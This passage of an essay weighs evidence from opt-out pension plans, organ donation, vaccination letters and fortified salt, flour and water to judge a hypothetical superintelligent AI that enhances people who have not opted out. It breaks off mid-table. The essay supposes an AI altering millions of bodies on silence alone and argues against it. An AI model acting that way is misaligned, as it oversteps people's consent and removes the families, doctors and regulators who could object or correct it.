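Medical trials are a closer analogy to enhancement than pensions are, because they involve the body. In autumn 2024 a hospital in Padua, Italy, sent 2,967 staff a letter with the date, time and place of a flu vaccination already booked for them. Another 1,577 received only general information. *Nudging healthcare workers* (Daicampi, Cesaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that coverage rose from 14.6 to 24.7 percent among those with appointments and from 12.4 to 18.5 percent among the rest. The increase was 4.0 percentage points larger in the group with appointments, but the hospital did not assign the letters at random, so some of that difference may have another cause.

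Daicampi and colleagues say the letters led to about a third more vaccinations, but that figure compares only the two groups' final coverage, and the group with appointments started higher. If that group had improved only as much as the other, it would have reached 20.7 percent, so the real increase was closer to a fifth.

A randomised trial elsewhere in Italy had a similar result. According to *Interventions for COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*, researchers sent 2,000 adults in their fifties a letter that either explained how to book a Covid vaccination or gave them a booked appointment. *How can we promote vaccination of the mass population?* reports that 9.9 percent of those told how to book were vaccinated, compared with 13.1 percent of those given an appointment. *Effect of Opt-In vs Opt-Out Framing on Enrollment* reports a study in the United States in which researchers invited 1,759 people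 to join a Covid testing programme. About 22 percent joined under opt-in wording, compared with 27 percent under opt-out wording.

These effects are small partly because a booked appointment isn't a full default. Someone who ignores the letter stays unvaccinated, whereas someone who ignores a pension notice is enrolled. The effect can be much larger when the person is already in the room. *The Effect of Aligning Childhood Influenza Vaccination with Specific Well-Visits* describes a clinic in Singapore that changed infant flu vaccination from discretionary to a routine part of set check-ups. The share of infants receiving a first dose rose from 4.7 to 73.7 percent. The rise can't all be attributed to the default, because this was a before-and-after comparison without a control group and the clinic had also made it clear when to vaccinate.

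A later trial of advance directives broadly confirms the first. *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) reports on 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics, who each received one of the same three kinds of form. Among the 264 who returned a valid form, 63.5 percent chose comfort when it was already marked, 49.5 percent when nothing was marked, and 37.5 percent when life extension was marked.

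In the 2020 trial, however, the form patients received made no detectable difference to how many days they spent out of hospital, where they died or what their hospital care cost. The default changed what people wrote down about a future decision, but doctors and families could still influence the treatment itself. If an AI acted directly on people's silence, nobody would have that intermediate role.

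| Choice | Chosen when it was not the default | Chosen when it was | What the person still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a pension plan | 37% | 86% | Nothing |
| Comfort care, 2013 trial | 43% | 77% | Sign and return the form |
| Comfort care, 2020 trial | 37.5% | 63.5% | Sign and return the form |
| Covid vaccination in Italy | 9.9% | 13.1% | Turn up |

If the AI came to people's homes, the enhancement default would resemble the pension plan, because people who did nothing would be enhanced. If they had to travel to a clinic, it would be more like the vaccination letters, since anyone who stayed home would remain unenhanced. Requiring people to attend would therefore protect many of those who had never made up their minds.

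### When people override the default

People do reject defaults that they clearly dislike. When the United States introduced drug insurance for older people, the standard plan made them pay the first $250 a year themselves, and Halpern and colleagues note that most chose plans without that charge. *The effects of default nudges on promoting approval of welfare cuts* (Liu, Zhao and Zheng, 2023) mentions an experiment in which office staff turned the heating back up after the default thermostat setting was lowered by a large amount. In Padua, the booked appointments had no detectable effect on physicians, although the estimate for them was very imprecise. They may already have decided about the flu vaccine. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option.

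But an unwelcome default doesn't always fail. Liu and colleagues asked 310 Chinese employees to imagine that their employer planned to cut their pay to the basic salary during the pandemic. When employees had to register agreement, 51 percent accepted the cut. When they had to register an objection to refuse it, 67 percent accepted. No real pay was at stake, so this is weak evidence of what people would accept in life. It does suggest that people can lack a settled view on a proposal that is against their interests.

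We can estimate how many people's choices depend on the default by comparing opt-in with opt-out. In the company Madrian and Shea studied, 37 percent joined under opt-in, and 14 percent stayed out under opt-out. Assuming nobody deliberately goes against the default, the other 49 percent would have followed either one. The same calculation suggests that the default determined the choices of 34 percent of patients in the first end-of-life trial and 26 percent in the second. If the ageing treatment resembled these cases, and the AI treated people who did nothing under an opt-out rule, its choice between opt-in and opt-out would determine whether between about a quarter and a half of people were treated.

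That range is a guess, and the true figure could be lower or higher. It could be lower because some people hold firm views about enhancement and would probably refuse, such as the 28 percent in Immordino and colleagues' survey for whom no benefit would be enough. Also, even if a letter makes treatment the legal default, people still live in an untreated body until the appointed day, and many may see that body as the status quo. The figure could be higher because people have almost no experience of living for centuries or thinking with an altered mind, so their preferences may be even less settled than those of the dying patients. A recommendation from an AI that had already cured several diseases would also influence people more than an X on a form.

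High uptake under an opt-out rule would be poor evidence that the public had wanted the treatment. Of every 86 employees enrolled in the plan Madrian and Shea studied, 49 would not yet have joined if they had had to ask. Many of them would have joined later, and few may have minded being enrolled. But if an AI treated 86 percent of adults by default, it could not tell from that number which of them had wanted the treatment.

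## What opt-out organ donation changed and what it did not

In 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein made organ donation the most famous example of an opt-out default by comparing consent rates in 11 European countries. In the seven with opt-out rules, an average of 98 percent of people counted as consenting to donate (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, 2024). In the four with opt-in rules, the average was about 15 percent. England, Scotland and the Netherlands have since switched to opt-out, hoping for more organs.

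The 15 percent had signed up, whereas the 98 percent had merely not objected, and some of them had probably never heard of the rule. A parliament can therefore raise the figure from 15 to 98 percent without changing anyone's mind. Johnson and Goldstein also compared actual donations, which were only 16 percent higher in the opt-out countries, according to *Does changing defaults save lives*.

### Did more people become donors?

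A lot has to happen before a registered donor's organs can be transplanted. Fewer than one in a hundred people in the UK die in circumstances that allow donation, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the UK's donation service. Hospital staff have to recognise a possible donor in time, surgeons have to be available, and in most countries someone asks the family.

Many studies have found more donation under opt-out. *Does changing defaults save lives* reviewed 14 studies that compared countries, and on average donation was about 30 percent higher where the law presumed consent. One study that adjusted for health spending, mortality and religion found a difference of 16 to 32 percent, but several others adjusted for nothing. Studies of single countries before and after a switch mostly found gains too. Kidney donations roughly doubled after Belgium switched in 1986,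 though the study didn't account for other changes at the time. But in Chile, donations fell by 29 percent in the two years after the switch, and more families refused.

Countries with opt-out laws may also differ from the rest in ways that affect donation. Spain leads the world in deceased donation and has an opt-out system, but McLaughlin and Mays (2024), in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, found that the most striking difference between Spain and the UK was the higher priority Spain gives to donation. They add that governments usually introduce opt-out alongside other reforms.

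Dallacker and colleagues followed each country over time to avoid comparing unlike countries. Of 39 opt-out countries, only five had usable records from before and after a real change of practice: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7 percent a year under either rule. The switch to opt-out was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in the odds, with a plausible range from a 6.6 percent fall to a 3.5 percent rise. This makes an average gain of 30 percent unlikely, although the study covered only five countries and had no comparison group.

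*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. It estimated the law's effect by subtracting the change in the second group from the change in the first, which assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. By this estimate, the switch raised the number of deceased donors by 1.21 per million people a year, or 7 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.70 to 3.12, so there may have been no effect. Living donors, most of whom give a kidney, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29 percent, with an interval for the fall of 0.55 to 8.63.

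| Country | Opt-out began | Deceased donors per million | Living donors per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak Republic | 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
| Argentina | 2005 | +5.22 | −4.90 |
| Wales | 2015 | +4.92 | −3.64 |
| England | 2020 | −3.25 | −7.41 |
| Netherlands | 2020 | +1.61 | −2.20 |
| Scotland | 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55 |

The gains in Argentina and Wales are statistically clear, so opt-out may well help in some places. But if the averages are right, the law reduced the total number of kidneys donated. A deceased donor provides about 1.5 to 1.8 usable kidneys, so 1.21 more deceased donors would provide roughly two, while living donors gave 4.59 fewer. Deceased donors also give hearts and livers, which partly makes up for the lost kidneys.

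### Why living donation might fall

Güntürkün and colleagues call the fall in living donation "crowding out". They argue that people told about an opt-out law assume deceased donors now supply enough organs, and so feel less need to give a kidney themselves.

The first study surveyed 435 people in Germany, which has opt-in, and Austria, which has opt-out. The Austrians were more inclined to think there were enough organs and less willing to donate to a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger, but just as willing to donate to close family. In an experiment, 1,721 Germans and Austrians read about a country with either opt-in or opt-out, where either 15 or 85 percent of people were registered donors. Opt-out clearly reduced willingness to donate outside the family only when registration was high, which fits the explanation that people are less willing to donate when they think there are enough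 organs. In a second experiment, mentioning a shortage of organs made 1,582 Germans more willing to donate to strangers. In the last, with 1,225 people in Switzerland, a realistic account of how little opt-out achieves weakened the belief that there were enough organs.

These experiments measured what people said they would do, and they can't account for most of the fall. Güntürkün and colleagues report that altruistic donations made up only 10 percent of living kidney donations in the UK in 2019–20. Even if all of those donors had changed their minds, living donation would have fallen by 10 percent, not 29. The gap would be smaller if that count left out gifts to friends. The three countries that each show a clear fall on their own also switched to opt-out during the Covid pandemic, when hospitals postponed many operations. The pandemic affected the comparison group too, but not necessarily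 to the same degree.

So crowding out is plausible, but its size is uncertain. An enhancement default might have a similar effect if people believed the AI had taken care of ageing for everyone and so did less to help those whom the treatment had missed or failed.

### England's opt-out law

England's opt-out law took effect on 20 May 2020. An adult who has lived there for over a year and has expressed no decision now counts as consenting, which officials call deemed consent. Specialist nurses still speak to the relatives. McLaughlin and Mays explain that the relatives' legal role is to support the dead person's decision, not to make one, but in practice they can stop the donation. Legislators deliberately chose a soft opt-out law so that the state would not appear to be taking organs.

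The consent rate, the share of families approached who agree to or at least go along with a decision to donate, had been rising before the law. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Evaluation of the impact of opt out legislation on consent rates* projected that it would reach 73 percent without the law and 78 percent with it, assuming that opt-out would add 5 points. In 1,161 conversations between May and November 2022, the actual rate was 61 percent, 12 points below the projection without the law. After adjusting for religion, ethnicity and other factors, the statisticians found that the odds of consent were 29 percent lower than before the law, which is equivalent to a fall in probability from 68 percent to about 60.

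The law probably didn't cause the decline. It took effect during the first lockdown, and according to the evaluation, it may never be possible to separate its effect from the pandemic's. But England's consent rate was 68.6 percent in the first year of the law, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025), and fell only afterwards. In Northern Ireland, the rate dropped from 78.9 to 64.9 percent in the two years before its own opt-out law took effect, though those figures cover only about a hundred families a year. The Organ Donation Joint Working Group's *A Bolder, Braver Approach for Organ Donation in the UK* notes that public support for the health service fell over the same period.

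Still, the promised rise never came. When the working group published its report in January 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant acknowledged that legislation alone was not enough to increase consent. The UK consent rate has since fallen again, from 59 to 57 percent in the year to March 2026. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) reports 1,429 deceased donors that year, compared with 1,397 four years earlier. Over the same four years, the number of patients waiting for a transplant grew from 6,260 to 8,280.

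Families agree to donation far more often when they know the person wanted to donate than when the law deems the person to have consented. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reports that deemed consent applied in 1,092 cases in 2025–26 and that families refused in 602 of them (55 percent). When relatives knew that the person had said yes, almost 90 percent agreed. This difference overstates the effect of knowing the person's wishes, because people who register as donors probably tend to come from families that favour donation anyway. Families also refuse for reasons other than doubt about the person's wishes, since 167 overruled a decision to donate that they knew about.

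The default may also have led fewer people to register as donors. In *Health of the Donor base*, a paper for the board of NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the opt-out system in England, Pettitt (2025) reports that members of the public think they no longer need to do anything. First-time donor registrations fell from about a million in 2019–20 to 727,000 in 2024–25, although the end of two recruitment partnerships contributed to the drop. First-time refusals rose from 50,000 to 116,000 between one April-to-September period and the next, partly because of negative news stories. Five years after England adopted the opt-out default, Pettitt says that deemed consent "should be the exception" and proposes persuading 70 percent of the population to opt in.

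### How much silence reveals

Relatives who hesitate over a deemed yes may be reading the evidence correctly. By September 2025, 42 percent of the UK population had opted in and about 4 percent had opted out, which leaves 54 percent who had recorded nothing. Pettitt puts public support for donation at 72 percent in 2023. Suppose that everyone who opted in is a supporter and everyone who opted out is not. Then the silent group contains

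72 − 42 = 30 percent of the population who support donation, and 28 − 4 = 24 percent who don't.

On these figures, 30 out of 54 silent people, or 56 percent, support donation. The estimate is rough, because the register's percentages include children and some of the 28 percent may be undecided. But it suggests that a nurse who took silence alone as support would be wrong nearly half the time.

If people could not record a yes, 96 percent would be silent, and three-quarters of them would be supporters. When people can opt in, the authorities learn a great deal about those who do, but the silence of everyone else becomes weaker evidence of consent. The same would happen if an AI accepted early requests for the ageing treatment, because the keenest people would ask for it and those who remained would be more doubtful.

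Surveys may overstate how many people want to donate. *Nudging to donate organs* (Beraldo and Karpus, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who wants to donate because it would save lives but also wants not to because of a religious belief. She might sincerely tell a pollster that she favours donation before she has decided which reason matters more to her. Beraldo and Karpus argue that a donor default gives people what they themselves want only if they had a definite preference before the default was introduced. The register doesn't distinguish procrastinators like Sunstein's Edna, who may have had such a preference, from people who avoided the subject or took the default as expert advice.

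### An AI with no family or doctor in between

In Austria, which has perhaps the strictest opt-out system, doctors remove organs without consulting the family unless the dead person had opted out. *Does changing defaults save lives* reports that transplant rates are half as high in countries where the law requires the family's consent, though those countries may differ in other ways. An AI that enhanced people who had said nothing, without asking anyone else, would not face refusals from their families, but it would know no more than a British nurse does about what those people wanted.

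The British figures allow a rough estimate of how often relatives block donations that the dead person would or would not have supported. If 56 percent of the 1,092 people with deemed consent supported donation, about 480 did not. Families refused in 602 cases, so at least 120 refusals blocked a donation the dead person would have supported, and as many as 480 may have blocked one the person would not have supported. A system that relied on silence alone would have blocked none of the supported donations, but it would have taken organs from all 480 people who did not support donation.

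In organ donation, it is reasonable to accept the risk of taking organs from someone who would have objected, since each refusal may deprive several patients of a transplant. The same risk is harder to accept for enhancement, because a person enhanced by mistake has to live with the result. Relying on silence is therefore more dangerous for enhancement than the evidence from organ donation suggests.

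Relatives and doctors also help the public to trust the system. Brazil adopted presumed consent in 1997 and repealed it a year later, after people feared that doctors would put harvesting organs before saving lives. Critics also worried that poor and illiterate Brazilians would be less able to opt out. People would have more to fear from an AI that altered the bodies of millions of living people, with nobody in a position to object for those who stayed silent.

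A superintelligent AI would do better than families in one respect, because it could honour every recorded decision, including those like the 167 that relatives overruled. But it could also do that under an opt-in system. If it treated silence as consent when it could have asked, it would remove a safeguard, and silence would still be weak evidence of what the person wanted.

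## Fluoride, folic acid and iodine given to whole populations

Governments and companies add iodine to salt, folic acid to flour and fluoride to tap water, and most people who consume these never decided to. Unlike opt-out organ donation, which takes effect only after death, these additives alter the bodies of living people. Their measured benefits range from a very large gain in intelligence with iodine to preventing decay in about a quarter of a baby tooth per child, on average, with fluoride. The effort needed to avoid them varies almost as much.

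### Iodised salt

The body uses iodine to make thyroid hormones, which a fetus needs for its brain to develop. Even a mild shortage during pregnancy can lower a child's intelligence. Food gets its iodine from soil and water, which contain little of it in some regions, such as the area around the Great Lakes. The Morton Salt Company began distributing iodised salt across the United States in 1924.

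Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, estimated how iodised salt affected American intelligence. They measured each area's earlier iodine deficiency by the share of First World War draftees with goitre, a swelling of the thyroid that iodine deficiency causes. They then compared Second World War recruits born just before and just after salt was iodised. The recruits' records didn't include test scores, but the army sent men with higher scores to its air force more often. In iodine-poor areas, men born after the change were more likely to join the air force than men born before it, and this increase was larger than in areas that had always had enough iodine. From the size of the difference, Feyrer and colleagues inferred that iodised salt raised IQ by about one standard deviation, or 15 points, in the most deficient quarter of the population.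 They attribute roughly a decade's worth of the long rise in American IQ scores to iodised salt.

Comparing areas in this way removes the effect of anything that improved across the whole country, such as schooling. It can't remove the effect of anything that improved at the same time only in iodine-poor areas, and converting air force postings to IQ points adds more uncertainty. A second study makes a real effect more believable. In *When It Rains It Pours*, Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues compared people whose mothers had access to iodised salt during pregnancy with people born slightly earlier, in states with high and low deficiency. They found that income rose by 11 percent and labour force participation by 0.68 percentage points. Young women accounted for most of the gain, whereas the army records covered only men, so neither study is a direct check on the other.

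Iodised salt also killed people. A thyroid that has lacked iodine for decades can overproduce hormones when iodine suddenly arrives, which strains the heart. Feyrer and colleagues found a large increase in thyroid-related deaths after 1924 and estimated that roughly 10,000 people died. Most were older people in the most deficient areas, while most of the benefit went to children not yet born. The benefits to the whole population probably still outweighed the harm, but introducing iodine more slowly and warning people with goitres might have saved many of those lives.

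American law has never required iodine in table salt. Anyone who wants to avoid iodised salt can buy plain salt, which is on the same shelf at about the same price. Its label must state that it does not supply iodide, "a necessary nutrient". Opting out is harder elsewhere, since more than 120 countries require iodisation in some form and India bans the sale of uniodised salt for people to eat.

### Folic acid in flour

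The neural tube is the part of an embryo that becomes the brain and spinal cord. It closes about four weeks after conception, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. If it fails to close, the baby may have spina bifida, which can cause lifelong paralysis, or anencephaly, which is fatal.

Britain's Medical Research Council published the decisive trial of folic acid in 1991. It recruited 1,817 women in seven countries who had already had a pregnancy affected by a neural tube defect and so ran a high risk of another. The researchers randomly assigned them to take folic acid, other vitamins, both or neither. The trial stopped early because the result was clear. Among women whose outcome was known, 6 of the 593 who took folic acid had an affected pregnancy, compared with 21 of the 602 who did not, a reduction of about 72 percent. The other vitamins made no clear difference.

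Advising women to take folic acid pills works poorly because they have to start before they conceive. A study of almost half a million women in England found that only 31 percent of those pregnant in 2011–12 had done so. Adding folic acid to flour also reaches women who don't take the pills. After Canada made this compulsory in 1998, neural tube defects fell by 46 percent, from 1.58 to 0.86 per 1,000 births. This was only a before-and-after comparison, but the rate fell most in the provinces where the defects had been most common, as one would expect if folic acid was responsible.

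Britain took much longer. *The Bread and Flour (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2024* require millers to add 0.25 milligrams of folic acid to every 100 grams of non-wholemeal flour made from common wheat, starting on 13 December 2026. Shops may sell existing stock until it runs out. The rest of the United Kingdom has matching rules, and the Northern Ireland Department of Health notes that more than 80 countries already fortify flour this way. It expects the change to prevent around 200 cases of neural tube defects a year across the UK, a reduction of around 20 percent according to the British government's guidance page *Folic acid*, updated in July 2026.

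The British estimate is far below the trial's 72 percent, partly because the dose is much smaller. Women in the trial took 4 milligrams a day, and someone would have to eat 1.6 kilograms of the fortified flour to get that much. But Canada saw a larger fall with even less folic acid in its flour than Britain's will have, so either the British estimate is too low or something else contributed to Canada's fall.

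The best-established worry is that large doses of folic acid can hide vitamin B12 deficiency, which is most common in old age. They can correct the anaemia that often alerts doctors to the deficiency, while nerve damage continues. The dose in flour is probably too small to do this often. A 2013 analysis of trials with almost 50,000 participants found no significant increase in cancer, which some researchers had suspected folic acid might promote. The doses in those trials were mostly well above those in flour.

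A British shopper can avoid added folic acid by buying wholemeal bread. The Real Bread Campaign (2024) lists other exempt flours, including spelt, durum, einkorn and emmer, and any flour from mills producing less than 500 tonnes a year. On packaged bread, manufacturers list the added nutrients after the wheat flour, according to Campden BRI, a food research company. Shoppers can therefore opt out by checking labels and choosing a different loaf, but this is harder in a restaurant, where bread usually comes without an ingredient list.

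Men and older women also eat bread fortified with folic acid, but the main benefit goes to other people's babies. For most people who eat the bread, the default is therefore less like automatic enrolment in a pension and more like Sunstein's example of automatic giving to charity, except that it costs them almost nothing.

### Fluoride and teeth

Fluoride makes tooth enamel more resistant to decay. Suppliers in about 25 countries add it to tap water, and more than half of Americans drink fluoridated water. The recommended level in the United States is 0.7 milligrams per litre.

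The best summary of the benefit is *Water fluoridation for the prevention of dental caries* (Iheozor-Ejiofor, Walsh and colleagues, 2024), a review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. It includes 157 studies, none of them randomised, and separates the results at 1975, when fluoride toothpaste had become widespread. In two later studies, covering 2,908 children, starting fluoridation prevented an average of 0.24 decayed, missing or filled baby teeth per child. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.52, so there may have been no benefit. The share of children with no decay in their baby teeth was 4 percentage points higher, though that estimate was also uncertain. The reviewers found no eligible studies of decay in adults and too little evidence to say whether fluoridation narrows the gap between rich and poor children.

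Fluorosis is the marking that forms on permanent teeth when young children swallow too much fluoride. According to the review, with 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per litre of water, about 40 percent of people had some fluorosis, and about 12 percent had enough to affect how their teeth looked. Fluoridation didn't cause all of this, because toothpaste and food contain fluoride too.

A benefit of a quarter of a tooth may still be worthwhile if fluoridation is cheap. The British Dental Association welcomed the review and argued that fluoridation costs little per head (Peakin, 2024, *Fluoridation has role to play in fight against decay, say dentists*). That is a good reason for a council to consider it, but no guide to how much the council should discount the benefit because some people would rather not drink fluoridated water.

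### Fluoride and IQ

In August 2024 the US National Toxicology Program, a government body that reviews evidence on toxic substances, concluded with moderate confidence that children have lower IQs where drinking water contains more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre. Fluoridated American water contains less than half that, at 0.7 milligrams per litre. The Program had too little evidence to say whether this lower level affects IQ, and none of the studies of children's IQ it reviewed came from the United States.

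A month later, a federal judge in California nevertheless ruled that fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per litre presents an unreasonable risk. ADA News' *ADA calls for EPA to appeal on fluoride* quotes Judge Edward Chen's warning that Americans risk losing more than four IQ points. He ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to respond with regulation but did not specify what kind.

As a safety margin, regulators commonly want people's exposure to be no more than a tenth of the dose at which harm appears. Chen reasoned that even if harm began only at 4 milligrams per litre, the safe level would be 0.4, and fluoridated water contains nearly twice that. One can accept this argument and still think that fluoridated water probably doesn't lower IQ.

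The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the ruling on 21 May 2026, holding that Chen had taken over the case from the two sides (*Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026). After the first trial, both sides eventually asked him to decide on the evidence they had presented. He insisted on waiting for the National Toxicology Program's report, which they had agreed not to use, and then held a second trial. The appeals court ordered him to decide again using only the record of the first. It did not decide whether fluoridated water is unsafe (Beveridge & Diamond, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*). The Supreme Court gave the plaintiffs until 18 October 2026 to ask it to hear the case.

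Recent American research mostly suggests that fluoride is not harmful at the usual dose. The Campaign for Dental Health's *Appellate Court Rules in Favor of the EPA in Fluoride Matter* describes two studies that found no damage to IQ, one from November 2025 with nearly 27,000 people and one from April 2026. The Campaign promotes fluoridation, so its choice of studies may not be neutral. Natural News' *Could Drinking Water Affect Babies' Brain Development* (2026) reports that a study of 2,514 American children linked fluoride exposure before birth to lower scores for memory and problem-solving. Natural News is known for unreliable health coverage, so its account should carry little weight unless the study itself confirms it.

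Politicians have acted before the science is settled. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025. Terrell (2026) complained in *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down*, a December article in a magazine hostile to fluoridation, that dental and public health groups had weakened or killed similar bills. Some local governments have stopped fluoridation on their own, including Davie County, North Carolina, in August 2026. Officials there cited individual choice as well as shortages, according to *Davie County ends water fluoridation after supply chain problems* (Blythe, 2026). The EPA is conducting an expedited review of fluoride's toxicity.

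### Comparing the exits

Someone who objects to fluoride can't buy a different kind of tap water. Ordinary jug filters remove little of it. A reverse-osmosis filter removes most, but it costs far more, and tenants may not be allowed to install one. A family of four who switched to bottled water and drank two litres each a day would need about 2,900 litres a year. They would still swallow fluoride in tea at a friend's house or soup in a canteen.

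| | Iodised salt, US | Folic acid in flour, UK | Fluoridated water, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid it | Buy plain salt | Buy wholemeal or another exempt flour | Buy bottled water, install a special filter or move |
| Estimated benefit | About 15 IQ points in the most deficient quarter | About 20% fewer neural tube defects expected | About a quarter of a baby tooth per child, possibly nothing |
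| Known or suspected harm | Thyroid deaths when introduced | May hide B12 deficiency | Marked teeth; disputed effect on IQ |
| Law, December 2026 | Voluntary | Compulsory for most millers from 13 December | Banned in Utah and Florida; required in some other states |

Water fluoridation is the least beneficial of these defaults and the hardest to opt out of, because one pipe happens to serve the whole street. A planner therefore can't assume that opting out will be easiest where the case for the default is weakest. Vaccine exemptions offer better evidence on how much effort opting out may reasonably require.

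Individuals can add fluoride far more easily than they can remove it. In a town without fluoridated water, anyone who wants fluoride can buy toothpaste that contains it. So a council that only wants as many people as possible to get what they choose should leave fluoride out of the water. The usual objection is that children don't buy their own toothpaste, and the ones whose parents don't buy it need fluoride most. This is plausible, but Iheozor-Ejiofor and colleagues found too little evidence on it.

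### "Mass medication"

Opponents call fluoridation mass medication. Unlike a doctor prescribing a drug, a water company doesn't examine its customers, choose a dose for each of them or ask for their consent. The dose depends on how much water someone drinks, and babies fed on formula made with tap water take in a lot of fluoride for their size. The objection is much weaker against iodised salt, because anyone who objects can buy salt without iodine.

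Defenders reply that fluoride occurs naturally in water and that suppliers only adjust the amount. They add that tap water has to contain some level of fluoride, and that leaving it low is also a decision, which causes some children to lose teeth. This is Thaler and Sunstein's argument that no arrangement is neutral, and it has the same weakness here. A council isn't entitled to raise the level of fluoride just because some level is unavoidable. Arsenic occurs naturally in water too, and nobody thinks that this permits adding any. The case for fluoridation has to be that its benefit is large enough, and its harm and intrusion small enough, to justify it.

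In its 2007 report *Public Health*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, ranked policies by how much they interfere with choice. At the bottom of this "intervention ladder", the government does nothing or only monitors the situation. The next steps, in order, are informing people, making healthy choices easier, changing the default, offering incentives, imposing disincentives, restricting choice and removing choice altogether. Each step up needs a stronger justification. The Council's example of a changed default is a restaurant that serves something healthier than chips as the standard side dish but still lets customers order chips.

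By that standard, iodised salt is low on the ladder, because plain salt is sold next to it. Flour with added folic acid is higher, because the law requires most millers to add it, which leaves shoppers less choice. Fluoridated water is a default only for people who can afford to avoid it, and for a poor tenant it is near the top. The same would be true of an enhancement default that reached people through the air or the water supply, even if the AI sincerely promised to respect refusals.

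Philosophers have criticised the ladder for treating inaction as the least intrusive policy. Angus Dawson argues that the ladder gives liberty too much priority over other values. Griffiths and West proposed a version that places policies above zero if they increase people's autonomy and below zero if they reduce it. Giving iodine can increase autonomy, because a child whose brain develops normally has more choices in life than one whose brain doesn't. Doing nothing would not respect anyone's liberty. This argument works best for children, since an adult who has refused a treatment doesn't become freer by receiving it.

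The Nuffield Council recommended that local communities decide democratically whether to fluoridate their water, partly because the evidence was weak. In England, ministers have made this decision since 2022. A local vote lets a community opt out, but outvoted residents still get fluoridated water.

### From deficiency to improvement

A supporter of the cognitive change could cite iodine as a precedent. Few people regret that American children got iodised salt. The supporter could argue that the salt was good because it helped them think better, and that "normal" is only a statistical range. If it was right to raise someone's IQ from 85 to 100, why would it be wrong to raise someone else's from 100 to 115?

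This is a persuasive argument about what is valuable. The reversal test supports it, and the normal range has also shifted over time. An average American of 1920 would score well below average on a modern IQ test, so an improvement that one generation would have called enhancement may look to a later one like correcting a deficiency.

But the evidence for correcting a deficiency is of little use in judging whether to go further. Once the body has enough iodine, more does not raise intelligence, and a large excess can damage the thyroid. In 1924, people could also see what life was like with enough iodine, because millions of healthy, clear-thinking Americans had always lived where it was plentiful. There is no such comparison for the cognitive change, since nobody yet has the mind it would produce. The ageing treatment is an intermediate case, because doctors know a great deal about the body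 at twenty-five but nothing about what would happen if it stayed that way for three hundred years.

The iodine precedent is also weaker on consent, because most of its cognitive benefit went to children who were not yet born and could not be asked. Waiting until they could choose would have been useless, since the damage happens in the womb. Folic acid is similar. These cases resemble the emergency exception to the permission rule, in which a patient can't answer and delay does lasting harm. A competent adult considering a better memory can answer, and usually loses little by waiting. Iodine therefore supports giving people what they need for normal development before they can choose, and perhaps some improvements beyond it that are possible only before birth, but not altering adults' minds just because they haven't opted out.

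Fluoride fits the deficiency model worst. It is not an essential nutrient, and water suppliers add it to make teeth harder than the local water would leave them. That makes it the closest of the three to enhancing healthy people. It is also the most disputed, though the difficulty of opting out may explain the dispute just as well.

### When the evidence changes after adoption

When Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to fluoridate its water in 1945, toothpaste contained no fluoride. The large benefit measured in the early trials may have been real. It shrank because people began getting fluoride from toothpaste as well, but most water suppliers that had made fluoridation the default kept it. The case for a town to start fluoridating today is much weaker than it was for Grand Rapids.

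The courts have been slow to review the evidence of harm. Opponents petitioned the EPA in 2016, and ten years later no ruling on the safety of fluoridated water stands. If the case returns to Judge Chen, he must ignore the National Toxicology Program's report. Utah and Florida quickly banned fluoridation, but the same report didn't establish any harm at the dose they banned. A government can thus keep a default after the evidence stops supporting it, or drop one before the evidence shows harm.

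A city can stop adding fluoride to its water. Calgary in Canada did so in 2011, and researchers later found more tooth decay there than in Edmonton, which had continued. Calgary's residents voted to bring fluoride back, and the city resumed in 2025. Nobody could test a permanent change to the brain by stopping it and comparing the results, which is one reason to value being able to reverse a decision.

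Calgary's experience was informative because it could be compared with Edmonton's. Researchers could estimate the effects of iodine by comparing areas that had needed it with areas that hadn't, but it still took about ninety years before Feyrer and colleagues estimated the number of deaths. If an AI enhanced nearly everyone at once, the only people left for comparison would be those who had refused. They might be older, more religious or more cautious than the rest, so a slow harm from the treatment could easily be mistaken for a difference in temperament. An AI could avoid this by first treating people who asked, then introducing the default to everyone else region by region, in random order. Waiting for the cognitive change would do little harm. But some people in the last regions would die before the ageing treatment reached them, so the AI would have to let anyone there who wanted it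 ask for it early, which would put those regions under an opt-in rule until their turn came.

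## How hard opting out should be, judged by vaccine exemptions

Friction is the part of the burden of opting out that comes from the procedure itself, such as forms and appointments. American states have imposed very different amounts of friction on parents who don't want their children vaccinated. State records show roughly how many parents friction stops from opting out, but provide less information about who those parents are.

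### A simple model

Suppose that a person opts out when the loss they expect from staying in, *L*, is greater than their exit cost, *c*:

*L* > *c*.

An opt-out form takes far more effort for some people than for others. It screens out the weakest objections, since someone who won't fill it in perhaps doesn't mind very much, but it can also screen out stronger objections from people who find it hard to complete.

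Suppose 1,000 salaried employees and 1,000 shift workers all object to the cognitive change. Each person rates how bad they expect the change to be from 0 to 100, and the ratings are spread evenly over that range in both groups. Refusing requires an appointment at a clinic. The salaried employees can go on full pay, so they rate the trouble of going at 5 on the same scale. The shift workers lose a day's wages, have to find childcare and dread arguing with a doctor, so they rate it at 40.

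| To refuse, a person must | Cost to salaried employees | Salaried employees who refuse | Cost to shift workers | Shift workers who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
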